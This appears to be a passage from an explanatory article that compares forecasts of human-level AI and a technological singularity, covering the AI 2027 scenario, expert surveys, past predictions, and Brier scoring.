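In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and its users may be unusually interested in AI. The figures for experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These figures are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. Multiplying this by the conditional chance of arrival by 2050 gives roughly a 40 per cent chance overall by that year.

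Much of the spread between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from differences in how the questions define the machine. A system could meet the first Metaculus definition and still be mediocre at legal work. None of the definitions requires the machine to be able to improve itself or economic growth to accelerate, so correctly predicting when one of them will be met would not establish when a singularity will occur.

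The last two rows, from a survey of 2,778 researchers organised by AI Impacts, are harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the automation of every task. They may have pictured whole jobs as including relationships and responsibilities that a list of tasks leaves out. Whatever the reason, their forecasts moved so much when the question changed that they do not have a settled view about the date.

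Cautious expert forecasts have also been badly wrong. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since events with a 2 per cent chance do happen, but the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

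### Trends and scenarios

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, combines trends in computing and AI ability with a month-by-month story. In the story, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research, and is vastly superhuman by the end of the year. The title made the date seem firmer than it was. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028 when the scenario appeared, and some of his co-authors expected it to take longer.

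The forecast behind the story relied partly on time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete. It gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together cannot push the total beyond

$$\frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

Time horizons then become infinite in under four years, whether they start at one minute or one hour. The blogger titotal criticised this in 2025. As with von Foerster's forecast, the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. There was some reason to expect acceleration, since a system that has learned to plan may need few new skills to handle longer tasks, but a few years of data could not show that the acceleration would continue for dozens of doublings.

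In February 2026 the scenario's authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were roughly on track. At that pace, the events predicted for March 2027 would happen around March 2028, and those predicted for December 2027 around May 2029. The authors had good reason to grade themselves leniently, but they still reported slower progress than they had predicted. Even 65 per cent of the scenario's pace is very fast.

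In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress at the leading company 50 per cent faster by early 2026. That is within the range of 30 to 80 per cent implied by Anthropic staff's estimate of their own productivity, though their estimate was probably too high. The hardest predictions are for 2027, when AI takes over the research itself, so early success with coding tools is only weak evidence about them.

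The group's dates have also moved in both directions. In December 2025 it published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, a faster pace that moves such forecasts earlier. Forecasters should revise their dates as evidence arrives, but if a few months of data can move the date by years, a precise year is a poor summary of what they know.

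### Scoring prophets and sceptics

The fairest way to score a forecast is to check what the predictor expected, by when, and whether their reasons held up. Jin and colleagues list several predicted dates for a singularity, two of which have passed. Good expected it within the 20th century, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the date as 2021 in a 1996 essay.

| Forecast | Claim | Position at the end of 2026 |
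|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity in 2021 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Probably wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | A singularity between 2005 and 2030 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Undecided |
| Sterling, 2013 | A singularity is "just not happening" | Right so far, with no deadline |
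| Naam, 2014 | No singularity for "quite a long time" | Right so far, with no clear deadline |

People often merge two of Vinge's predictions. The first, which Naam quotes, was that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. No such intelligence existed in 2023. A defender could say that the means existed and nobody had yet used them properly, but that reading makes the prediction barely testable. The second prediction was a wider range of dates that runs to the end of 2030, so it has about four years left. Vinge was more accurate about the kind of change to watch for, since AI is now taking over higher levels of work, much as he described.

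Kurzweil's 2029 date has an unusually clear test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by then. The rules have three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that, after five-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A two-hour interview gives an expert judge far more opportunity to find a weakness, but Kurzweil's side of the bet looks much stronger than it did in 2013. A win would show that machines can pass for people, which is well short of the merger with machines he expects in 2045.

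His wider record depends heavily on who scores it. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong recruited volunteers to judge 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they rated more than half as clearly false. Many were about how quickly people would adopt a technology, which is harder to predict than how quickly its price will fall.

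A sceptic has an easier task, because someone who says that a singularity is not coming will be right every year until it comes, even if the reasons are bad. Sterling's claim in his essay for Edge was right in 2013 and still is, but he also said that "all the symptoms are absent", which is no longer true. Companies now openly pursue automated AI research, and models have some usable information about their own states. Sterling didn't say how long the symptoms would stay absent, so he can't claim credit for a successful forecast.

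Naam, a sceptic about AI, gave more detail, so his predictions are easier to assess fairly. He was right that people would want capable AI assistants without caring whether they were sentient, but wrong to expect that a lack of incentives would keep work on powerful AI small. He also overestimated how quickly supercomputers would improve. He expected them to become about 100 times faster every ten years, and so to be able to simulate a whole human brain in real time by roughly 2035 to 2040. The speed of the fastest publicly ranked machine grew about 51-fold between June 2013 and November 2024, or about 30-fold per decade.

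Probabilities would make these comparisons much fairer. The Brier score, a standard measure, is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in 2013 a believer had given a 50 per cent chance of a singularity by 2030, and a sceptic 1 per cent. If none happens, the believer scores 0.25 and the sceptic 0.0001. If one does, the believer still scores 0.25, but the sceptic scores 0.98. A sceptic who had said 10 per cent would score 0.01 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, giving up very little for a less disastrous mistake.
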